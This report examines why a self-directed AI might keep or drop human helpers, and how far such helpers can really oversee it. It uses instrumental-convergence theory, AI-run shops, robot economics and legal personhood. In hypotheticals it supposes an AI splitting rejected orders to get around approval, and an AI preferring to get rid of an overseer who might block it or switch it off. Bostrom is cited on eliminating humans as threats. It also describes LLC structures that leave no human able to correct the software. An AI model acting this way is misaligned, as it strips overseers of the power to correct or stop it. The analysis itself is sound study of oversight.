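# Why a self-directed AI might keep a human helper, and what that means for human oversight

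## Helpers and overseers: the question and its terms

Some AI systems take a broad instruction and work on it for hours or days, choosing the steps along the way. Such a system can still need people, because it may have no hands, the law may not let it sign a lease in its own name, and some facts about a building or a neighbourhood are known only to someone who is there. An AI that depends on people would presumably keep them around, but they might not be able to oversee it. Whether the AI has a reason to keep a person at all is a separate question from whether a person kept for that reason can check the AI or stop it.

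A self-directed AI is one that sets its own intermediate goals and acts over long periods without step-by-step instructions. The term applies whether or not the AI is conscious. A helper is a person who supplies something the AI needs to pursue its task. An overseer is a person whose job is to check, correct or stop the AI.

An AI might run a small shop, choosing the stock, setting the prices and writing to suppliers. Its one human employee would carry goods in from the van, sign contracts, answer the AI's questions about customers and approve purchases before money leaves the account. Carrying, signing and answering are a helper's work, and approving purchases is an overseer's, but the employee would do both in the same eight hours for one wage.

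The same person is often both helper and overseer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide any supervised use of AI into a task layer, where people do the work, and an oversight layer, where people monitor it and intervene. The layers describe roles, so one person can belong to both. A radiologist who reads scans with a diagnostic tool is part of the task layer, and she is also part of the oversight layer whenever she overrides a wrong reading. This overlap is even more common with AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that developers design agents to ask their users for approval during a task, which blurs the line between using a system and overseeing it.

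### Why a system would keep a person, or stop keeping one

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the classic argument about such goals in machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain tendencies, which he called drives, "unless explicitly counteracted".

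His stock example is a robot built to play chess. Nobody gave the robot a wish to survive, but it can't play chess if it is switched off, so it scores any action that leads to this very low and has reason to prevent it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) applies the same reasoning to space, time, energy and matter. Having more of these helps with almost any goal, and the goal of winning at chess includes no concern for anyone hurt while the robot collects them.

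Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it. The philosopher Gallow takes the thesis to mean that we should be humble about what a superintelligent agent would ultimately pursue, but not about the means it would use.

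A self-directed AI could have reasons both to keep human helpers and to eliminate them. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own, since acquiring knowledge takes time and effort. That gives it a reason to keep an adviser. But he also notes that an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to eliminate threats to itself, and that humans might be such threats and are certainly physical resources. Such an agent could stop cooperating with people without any change in its goal. It would cooperate while it expected that to yield more digits, and stop if its situation changed so that it expected more from destroying its partners.

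Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of an agent acting in a universe made of separate regions. The agent holds a pool of resources, which determines the actions open to it in each region. Its utility function (a numerical score for how good it considers an outcome) is summed over the regions, and it takes the feasible strategy with the highest total. Extra resources can widen the agent's options and never narrow them, so it tends to take any action that enlarges the pool unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. In the model, the agent trades and cooperates as long as doing so brings in more than it could get by force or other means. They acknowledge that the mathematics is simple, and the agent always finds the best available strategy, which no real system does. The model is useful because it makes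 the key assumption explicit. The region where people live matters to the agent only for its resources, unless the agent's utility function gives weight to the state of that region.

For a single helper, the comparison fits on one line. Suppose the helper contributes an amount V to the AI's goal, costs c in upkeep and carries a risk r. Keeping the helper is then worth V − c − r. Suppose the best substitute contributes S after its own running costs, and getting rid of the helper costs x. Switching is then worth S − x. Keeping is the better choice when V − c − r > S − x. Write b for V − S, the helper's value over the best substitute, and rearrange:

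**b + x > c + r**

We call this the retention condition. All four quantities measure gains and losses to the AI's goal, in the same units and over the same period. In the shop, b is how much better business goes with the employee than with the best alternative, which might be a delivery robot, an agency worker or nobody. Notice pay, a legal dispute or a week's closure would count towards x, while wages and any time the system spends on explanations count towards c. The risk r is an expected loss, so a 5% chance of damage worth 100 gives r = 5.

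Take b = 40, x = 10, c = 20 and r = 5. The left side comes to 50 and the right side to 25, so the AI has reason to keep the employee, with plenty to spare. Now a cheap robot comes on the market that can carry the goods, and b falls to 10. The left side drops to 20 against the same 25, and the AI has reason to let the employee go. The employee is exactly as strong, honest and well informed as before. Only the alternative got better. (With the other figures fixed, the turning point is b = 15.)

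If b falls to zero but x rises to 30, the condition still holds, and the AI has reason to keep someone who contributes nothing extra, since dismissing them would cost too much. Suppose instead that b is 40 and x is 10 again, but the employee becomes a strict overseer who may well block purchases that the AI rates as profitable, or switch the system off. If that raises r from 5 to 35, the right side is 55 and the left side is 50, so the AI would do better without this person, even though they are a very useful helper. A person's power to stop the system can therefore count against keeping them, but it need not. If the AI's goal gives weight to being corrected, good corrections belong under b.

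The condition describes incentives and does not predict what any given system will do. A system may never make the comparison, may get it wrong, or may have no power to dismiss anyone. Its designers may also have built in a rule that overrides the result, a possibility Omohundro allowed for in his definition of a drive. Bostrom warns that convergent reasons do not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because the agent may find ways of acting on them that no one has thought of.

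Not everyone accepts the argument behind it, either. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls audience members at his lectures standing up, red in the face, to shout at him. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the researcher Mark Waser objects that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems would necessarily become ethical. In the retention condition, the claim about trade assumes that b stays large.

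### In the loop and on the loop

A human is *in the loop* when a person must act or approve before the system proceeds. A human is *on the loop* when the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and may step in. In the shop, an in-the-loop arrangement holds every order until the employee presses a button. Under an on-the-loop arrangement, the orders go out, and the employee sees a running list and can cancel them. If the employee does nothing, perhaps because a customer is at the counter, no orders go out under the first arrangement and all of them go out under the second.

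People use "in the loop" more loosely than this. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to several lines of work that have since merged. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents unintended harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the person's responses are also used for further training. An employee who approves an order for tea could be filling all three roles at once.

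*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, offers a finer scale. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role in each. The shop examples here are this report's own.

| Level | User's role | How the work divides | In the shop |
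|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The employee runs the shop and asks the AI for sales summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | The AI drafts the week's orders and the employee rewrites some of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over | The AI asks which tea the regulars prefer, then orders it |
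| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it hits a block, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action | The AI orders alone but needs approval above a set sum |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and has one emergency off-switch | The employee can read the order log or shut the whole system down |

The essay's main claim is that the level is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a crude one run unattended on a simple job. So the employee moves down the table only if someone decides on it, however much capability grows.

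Level 4 matters most here because the same person both helps and oversees the agent. The approver helps by supplying passwords and oversees by signing off on consequential actions, and the agent interrupts the approver for both. Level 5 is the closest to an on-the-loop arrangement, but the observer cannot cancel single orders and can only stop all of the agent's activity.

None of these labels determines how much control the person has. The University of Kent blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical AI system that sorts students' requests for support. A staff member sees a summary and can choose to approve, edit or refer. A diagram of the process would show a human decision point, but the reviewer may be unable to see why the system chose a category or what it left out, and may have dozens of cases waiting.

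### Real and nominal oversight

Real oversight is review by a person who has the information, time, skill and authority to change what the system does. Nominal oversight exists on paper, but removing it would not change outcomes. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the difference. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

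Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone whose options are what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or objecting in a workplace that ignores the person's objections by default. An unattractive option is still a real one, so an operator who could halt a whole production line has causal power even if halting it would be foolish. If the shop's AI splits every rejected order into smaller ones that need no approval, the "reject" button is a pseudo-option even though it works, because the purchases can still go through.

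Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. An employee who sees only a supplier's name and a total does not have it, but one who also sees the items, the usual price and the current stock probably does. A person with only a few seconds per order cannot use even good information, and if the time to cancel is short enough, they lose causal power as well.

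In this account, self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and the job itself can too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind drifts. Hitting a stop button by reflex still counts as self-controlled. Automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong) erodes both self-control and epistemic access.

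The remaining condition is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. An extreme example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer has full power and full knowledge but makes things worse. A more common problem is a conflict of roles. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also correct unfairness in the AI's shortlist, but can only do so by inviting people who look less suitable. The shop's employee faces a similar conflict if a bonus depends on full shelves, because every rejected order then costs the employee money. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on these conditions, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could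 make good intentions more likely, but acknowledges that designers cannot rule out bad ones.

Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility, so their shorthand for effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report the fault. They leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting.

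These conditions concern what the overseer has. Gaube and colleagues judge whether the oversight works by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The definition of nominal oversight also depends on results. If the shop's AI has placed only sensible orders so far, removing the employee's approval would have changed nothing, however alert the employee was, so the comparison between having and removing approval has to include orders that go wrong.

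Suppose, finally, that a wholesaler refuses to ship anything without a person's signature. The AI now needs the employee's signature, so b is high, but the signature works equally well whether or not the employee has read the order. Reading the order adds to b only when the employee catches something the AI would also count as a mistake, such as a double order of milk. It adds to r when the employee would object to something that serves the AI's goal, such as a cheap heater with a doubtful safety record. The retention condition can therefore hold for an employee who has none of the qualities that Sterz and colleagues require, and in a case like the heater it holds more easily if the employee signs without reading.

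## Physical work the AI cannot do itself

An AI that runs a shop can order a crate of milk, but it can't move the crate from the van to the fridge. It also can't smell whether the milk has gone off, mend the fridge or put up a shelf, unless someone has connected a machine that can.

The AI itself also runs on physical equipment. In its data centre, memory cards fail, cables work loose, and the cooling has to keep running. The data centre needs electricity from power plants, whose turbines and transformers wear out, and replacement processors from chip factories, whose delicate machines need their own technicians. An AI that lost every human worker tomorrow might run for a while, but it could not recover from the first serious breakdown unless machines could do the repair.

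Some of this work is much easier to automate than the rest. A factory owner can arrange a building around a robot that loads identical parts. Repair is harder because faults are irregular and often occur in cramped places designed for human arms. Construction falls somewhere between the two, with heavy, coarse work on the shell of a building and fiddly work inside it.

For all these jobs, it matters whether we apply the retention condition to one person or to people in general. A shop needs somebody to carry boxes, but thousands of people could do it. The best substitute for one porter is another porter, so b, the porter's value over the best substitute, is close to zero. Without any people, the shop would have to use a machine or leave the boxes in the van, so b for people in general can be very large. Most arguments that an AI would need people are about people in general, so they give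 little reason to expect it to keep any particular helper.

### Shops with an AI manager

A real shop now works much like the one in the example. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, took a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

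The shop needed people from the start. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Luna, the AI running the shop, scheduled nobody for opening day and had to get one of its two new employees to come in at the last minute. *On Running a Real Business*, a page about the shop written in Luna's voice, lists a body among the things Luna lacks. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

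By August, the shop run by the AI Luna had three employees and had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*. Luna had approved every request for time off, and the shop had to shut whenever that left nobody to work. Luna had full control of the stock, prices and bank account, but it could not sell anything over the counter without a person in the building.

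Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm in a similar way. An agent called Mona, powered by Google's Gemini, handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. "There's no API for a coffee maker," the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson joked to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Petersson guessed that full replacement of people was zero years away for a vending machine business, two for a company like Walmart and five for health care.

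These businesses are much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it were free to dismiss people. One of Luna's workers arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier, and responded with warnings and extra training. As Stan explains, it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna couldn't dismiss anyone on its own because the lab is the legal employer of all the staff. There's also no sign that Luna had been weighing anything like b against c beforehand.

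Petersson describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers, which is hard to reconcile with that episode. The staff also do some correcting. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the *New York Times* that Luna forgets things and that she has to "boss the boss" more than in a normal job. Her physical work puts her in the building, where she can see many of the AI's mistakes, but some kinds of physical help don't give the helper that view.

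### People as sensors

Sometimes an agent only needs a person to look at something for a few seconds. Agents can act on whatever is already digital, but they have to ask someone about the rest. Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge, calls this the observation gap in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. For example, an insurer's agent can open a claim for a damaged car, but it needs the driver to photograph the dent. Bhatt describes the person in this position as a "Human API", a menu of requests that the agent can call on.

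A single answer can set off a long chain of actions. In one of his examples, an agent suspects that a patient has a neurological condition and books her an MRI scan. After the scan, the agent processes the images, compares them with older ones, orders blood tests and books a specialist. None of these steps could happen if she had not gone for the scan, but the agent takes them all without asking her again.

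In Bhatt's example, a clinician who signs off on a treatment plan exercises authority, while one whom the agent merely prompts to check for a fever is "functioning as a thermometer". The agent depends on the clinician in both cases. Bhatt expects people to end up "less in the loop and more on call" as agents take over decisions but still ask them for readings.

Real jobs often fall between the two. A clinician who goes to take a temperature may also notice that the patient is confused, which a thermometer can't detect. Whether this affects the treatment depends on whether the agent accepts input other than a number and whether the clinician has authority to delay the plan. The system's designers decide both, and relying on the clinician for readings doesn't require them to allow either.

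Bhatt allows that robots and wearable devices may close parts of the gap, but he thinks agents' need for information will grow faster than the hardware can improve. He gives no figures, and this seems more likely for some observations than for others. In one of his examples, a resident near a bridge photographs the water level for a climate-risk agent. If the agent wants that reading every day, a fixed gauge would soon be cheaper. It would be much harder to replace the person in another example, who visits a new restaurant to report on the taste. Agents will probably rely on people longest for rare and varied questions, because nobody will install a device to answer a question once.

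RentAHuman.ai, launched in February 2026, is a marketplace for AI agents to hire people for physical tasks. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 job postings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through a direct software connection to the site and 204 through its ordinary web pages.

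AI agents did not necessarily post these 99 jobs on their own initiative. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that a person can use a programmatic channel directly, or may be supervising an agent that uses one. The count can also miss automated postings, because software that operates a web browser looks like a person using the site. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore treat 99 as a minimum for programmatic postings, but the number posted by autonomous AI could be higher or lower.

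The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about $1 million, and more than a third of the jobs paid under $10. Far more people were willing to work than there were jobs, and the postings drew 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 each. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a journalist looked for work on the site and earned nothing. With 29 applicants for a typical posting, even an agent that badly needs somebody to do a job loses almost nothing if one applicant drops out.

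The data come from one afternoon, about two weeks after the launch. About 92% of the jobs were open to people anywhere, although the site is advertised as a way for software to reach the physical world. Some of those jobs may still involve physical work, such as photographing the view from the worker's window, but many would not require the worker to be in any particular place.

### What robots could do by late 2026

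How long people stay useful for physical work depends mostly on robots. Five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Humanoid robots, which can in principle take over work in places built for people, are far scarcer. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Most could do little useful work, and buyers wanted them mainly for research or marketing. Shipments reached nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to market research cited in City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*.

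Some newer humanoid robots do production work. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that humanoids at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings load parts with a success rate above 98%. Each loading takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. The robots needed about 15,000 rounds of practice to grip the parts steadily. According to the article, humanoids are at least eight years away from welding, painting and assembling wiring in car plants.

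Humanoid robots still have trouble when the work changes. One at BMW's plant in South Carolina handled 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about 1,250 hours, but it performed the same operation throughout. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on humanoids in car factories, says these robots slow down or stop when the part or its position changes. Soft materials are also difficult. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes separating two pieces of fabric as a demanding test, because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it.

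Robots are improving fast, though, so an argument based on their current failures will probably need revising soon. Xiaomi reported 90.2% success for a humanoid fitting fasteners in its car factory in March 2026, and 98% by July, according to Playtech.ro's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto*. Figure, a US robot maker, tested its robots on chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. These are the companies' own numbers. A robot that fails at nearly half its chores still needs somebody nearby, and 1X, a rival, offers remote human supervision for tasks its home robot can't yet manage.

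Some of the new tasks are part of maintaining the hardware an AI runs on. At a Shanghai industrial fair in September, the robot maker AgiBot showed a machine inserting optical modules of the kind that link equipment in data centres, and another firm, Flexiv, showed arms plugging memory cards and cooling fans into running servers. A Shanghai factory already uses the memory-card system. Finding out why a server has failed, in a building full of other equipment, is harder than plugging in a card, but it is no longer safe to assume that the easier maintenance work needs a human.

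### When the robot becomes cheaper

A robot that costs less per hour than a worker is not necessarily cheaper, because it may do less in that hour. The fair comparison is the cost of getting one worker-hour's output from the robot:

**(price ÷ working hours + running costs + human attendance) ÷ relative speed**

Suppose a worker loads parts for $30 an hour and takes 15 seconds per part, as at the bearing factory. A robot takes 37.5 seconds, so its relative speed is 0.4. All the other figures are invented for illustration. The robot costs $120,000 and works 15,000 hours before it wears out, which comes to $8 an hour. Power and spare parts add $4 an hour. One technician, paid $40 an hour, looks after five robots, which adds $8 an hour for each.

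The robot therefore costs $20 an hour, which seems much cheaper than the worker. But it produces only 0.4 times as much per hour, so matching the worker's hourly output costs $50 ($20 / 0.4).

| Change from the starting case | Cost per robot-hour | Relative speed | Cost of one worker-hour's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | 0.4 | $50 |
| Price falls to $30,000 | $14 | 0.4 | $35 |
| Robot is free | $12 | 0.4 | $30 |
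| Loading time falls to 22.5 seconds | $20 | 0.67 | $30 |
| Loading time falls to 15 seconds | $20 | 1 | $20 |

In this example, using the robot would cost as much as using the worker even if the robot itself were free. Speed matters more than the robot's price, and the bearing factory's next target is a loading time of 15 seconds. At that speed, the robot costs $20 for work that costs $30 by hand.

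Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a much more favourable calculation. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of one $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. This leaves out running costs and assumes that the robot works at full human speed. With the table's $12 an hour for running costs and attendance, payback takes about ten weeks at full speed. At a relative speed of 0.4, the robot never pays for itself, because the $12 of labour it saves each hour only covers those costs.

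If the parts are worth making either way and both candidates produce the same output, b in the retention condition is just the robot's cost for that output. Keeping the worker is better when 50 + x > 30 + r in the starting case, and when 20 + x > 30 + r after the robot speeds up, where x is the cost of dismissal spread over the hours of work and r is the worker's risk. After the speedup, x would have to exceed r by more than $10 an hour. At equal speed, five robots do the work of five people and need one technician, who would be the last person left in the workshop.

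### If AI also speeds up the factories

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, considers what would happen if AI could do all the thinking involved in production and were used to build more machines. It divides the process into three stages. The example introduces one improvement at a time and otherwise holds the technology fixed.

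In the first, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could follow their work and advise them from moment to moment. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better guidance could make individual workers about twice as productive, and better organisation could make firms about three times as productive. Moving people from office work into manual work might double output again. Together these factors multiply to 12, which they round to about 10. The evidence for these estimates is fairly loose. It includes, for instance, the fact that the best workers within a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.

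This stage is surprising for the retention condition because people become more valuable to the AI just when, according to Forethought, their cognitive labour has stopped being useful. A worker who follows instructions through an earpiece could be worth several times as much as before and still have no say in what the factory makes.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and robot factories build more robot factories. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast it could double with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour. One compares the value that American manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its equipment, a ratio of 2.6 to 5.4. This suggests a doubling time of about two years, which they shorten because AI would run the factories better. The other is based on how soon a humanoid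 robot would earn back its cost. A simple calculation gives five months, which they lengthen because new factories cost money and take time to build, then shorten because AI labour would be cheap. Both estimates end up at about a year, although the appendix concludes with "a few years". The third stage is nanotechnology, with tiny machines that could double in number within days or weeks, but robots would already have replaced human workers by then.

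Binder reaches a similar figure with a different method. He takes government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 and replaces the human labour with robots and chips. He calculates that such an economy could double roughly every year if it reinvested its output, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Starting from today's economy, overall production would take several years to double. He thinks more people might work in factories during the boom, which fits the first stage in Davidson and Hadshar's scheme.

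Binder also considers tks that resist automation. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, so production can grow 20-fold before there are too few workers. If production doubles every year, that takes a little over four years, and he expects somebody to have automated the remaining tasks by then. For anyone who doubts that repair work will be automated so soon, this is the weakest step in the argument, because the last tasks left are the ones people have already tried hardest to automate without success.

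He expects regulation to slow the process but doubts it could stop it, because the profits would tempt some country to allow the robots. An Effective Altruism Forum user reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and objected that his analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the tables can show that an automated economy could reproduce itself quickly, but not when AI will be able to run one or whether governments will let it.

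Manufacturing limits are another reason for caution. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that converted car plants might make around a billion 80 kg robots a year, perhaps within five years, based on the total weight of the cars the world makes now (about 90 million a year at 1,500 kg each). Denain and Rivière base their estimate on parts. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes for its joints, and the world currently makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Their estimate is more careful, but it assumes that human engineers are in charge and leaves out robots that build robots, so it doesn't refute the faster scenarios.

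If production started at 10 million robots a year, the top of their plausible range, and doubled every year after that, the total would pass a billion in the seventh year. So even with good, cheap robots, replacing the billions of people who do physical work could take most of a decade, although each robot could cover more than one shift.

An AI could stop depending on people before all human jobs disappear. Binder points out that an economy built to make machines needs construction, machining and assembly, and that its growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Many people could still be doing work that other people want long after power plants and data centres can run without human workers.

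### People as a reserve for disasters

Even if robots become better than people at everything physical, an AI might still keep some people as emergency caretakers, suggests A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. A severe solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a fault that spread through every system could disable machines without injuring people. People are good at improvising, and if they relied on the AI for food and comfort, they would want to repair it.

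The case for keeping people as a backup depends on what they add to other precautions. A solar storm mainly threatens satellites and long power lines, so a robot stored unplugged should survive one. Metal shielding can protect electronics from an electromagnetic pulse. People rely on electricity for water and food, so a disaster that disabled every machine would leave the caretakers in serious trouble too. The case is stronger for faults that machines share. If all the robots run the same flawed software, a thousand spares may fail together, and people won't fail in that way. An AI could get some of the same protection from simple machines of a different design.

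Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster in which the AI would lose a million units, and that a human reserve raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points over the best alternative. Then b is 0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 100 units a year. If better spare machines cut that advantage to one point, b falls to 10. The reserve is also most dangerous when the AI is most helpless, because the caretakers might decide not to switch it back on. If the chance that they do damage on the scale of the disaster is one in 10,000 each year, r is 100, which cancels the larger benefit even before counting their upkeep.

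The real probabilities are unknown, so the argument can't show that people would be safe, and its author, A. Nobody, doesn't claim otherwise. A. Nobody concedes that a superintelligent AI would not truly need people, considers the scenario unlikely, and expects any reserve to be as small as possible and under strict control. A few thousand caretakers would be enough, and none of them would need any say over the AI while it was working normally.

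### What a worker can see of the purpose

Rivera can see roughly what her shop is for, and she notices when something is missing. Mehta and Deshkumar observe that workers who take single jobs on the marketplace RentAHuman see the description of a task but not the goal behind it. These workers also can't reliably tell who or what has hired them. The site's records include a field for the type of poster, but 300 of the 303 postings had the label "human", including all 99 that came through programmatic channels.

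The resident who photographs the river for a climate-risk agent knows that the water is high, but not whether her picture will trigger a flood warning, raise insurance premiums downstream or make no difference because six neighbours have sent the same one. She can correct a blurred photograph, but she has no way to notice if the agent's plan is bad. Sterz and colleagues would say that she lacks epistemic access. She would still lack it if she were the agent's only source and her picture were worth a thousand dollars to it.

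Bhatt proposes that people who do this work should have a right to know when an AI agent is directing them. That would fix the misleading label, but the resident would still not know what the photograph was for. He also wants agents to log every request they make to a person and what they did with the answer, so that auditors can check. Only someone with permission to read the log could learn the photograph's purpose from it, and by then the agent would already have used the photograph.

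## Legal standing and blame

Even if machines took over all the physical work in Luna's shop, someone the law recognises, such as a founder of Andon Labs, would still have to sign the lease.

In law, software is a tool or property. It can write a contract, but the contract binds the person or company that uses it. Money in a bank account belongs to the account holder, and the bank has to check who that is. Nobody can sue a program. Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot* that robots lack the legal status to sue or be sued.

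Legal standing matters most to the people on the other side of a deal. A wholesaler who delivers $5,000 worth of tea on credit wants someone to pursue if the bill goes unpaid. An AI with no assets and no legal existence can't be made to pay, so it needs a person or company to be liable for the debt.

### AI personhood in 2026

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights, duties or powers. Humans are natural persons, and companies are juristic persons. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the idea of a juristic person to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, who held that a monastery could have certain rights even though it had no soul. No US state treats an AI system as either kind of person, and several have passed laws to prevent this.

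Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to ban AI personhood since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted bans between 2022 and 2024. Tennessee's governor signed another in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Some newer bills list things an AI may not do, such as marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for a harm.

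These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases. Some legislators also want to stop people from blaming the software. LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel has requested a bill for 2027 so that nobody can escape a criminal charge by blaming an AI system.

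The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that it could be useful to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts. An AI with assets would have something to lose, so a court could fine it or cut off its computing power. AI Frontiers takes this proposal seriously but doubts that today's language models should have legal personhood. Hoel and Aguirre reject the proposal because they think almost any rights for AI would lead to further rights and eventually leave humans without power. They want the law to require natural persons to control AI systems. If Salib and Goldstein's proposal became law, an AI could be liable for its own debts and would have one less reason to keep a human helper.

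### Companies with no members

The bans on AI personhood don't settle whether an AI can run a company, which is already a legal person. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that it can, and without any human owner. His vehicle is the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners ("members") are not normally responsible for its debts. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how the company makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

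1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's hardware and intellectual property to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can still own property, make contracts and go to court, but it now acts only on the software's decisions. The software doesn't have to be intelligent. A company that fails to respond to a lawsuit can lose by default, so the software would need some way to hire a lawyer. The founder could arrange this by putting a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

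The fourth step is the controversial one. According to Bayern, the lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's working rules, and that New York's own rules let an LLC survive the loss of its last member in some situations. This shows that an LLC can exist for a while without members, which is less than Bayern needs to show. According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" involved.

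Bayern describes other methods in case a court insists on members. A founder could set up two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. If 20 of them are also paid to always vote no, no change can get more than 980 votes. The company would then have 1,000 human members, but none of them could correct the software.

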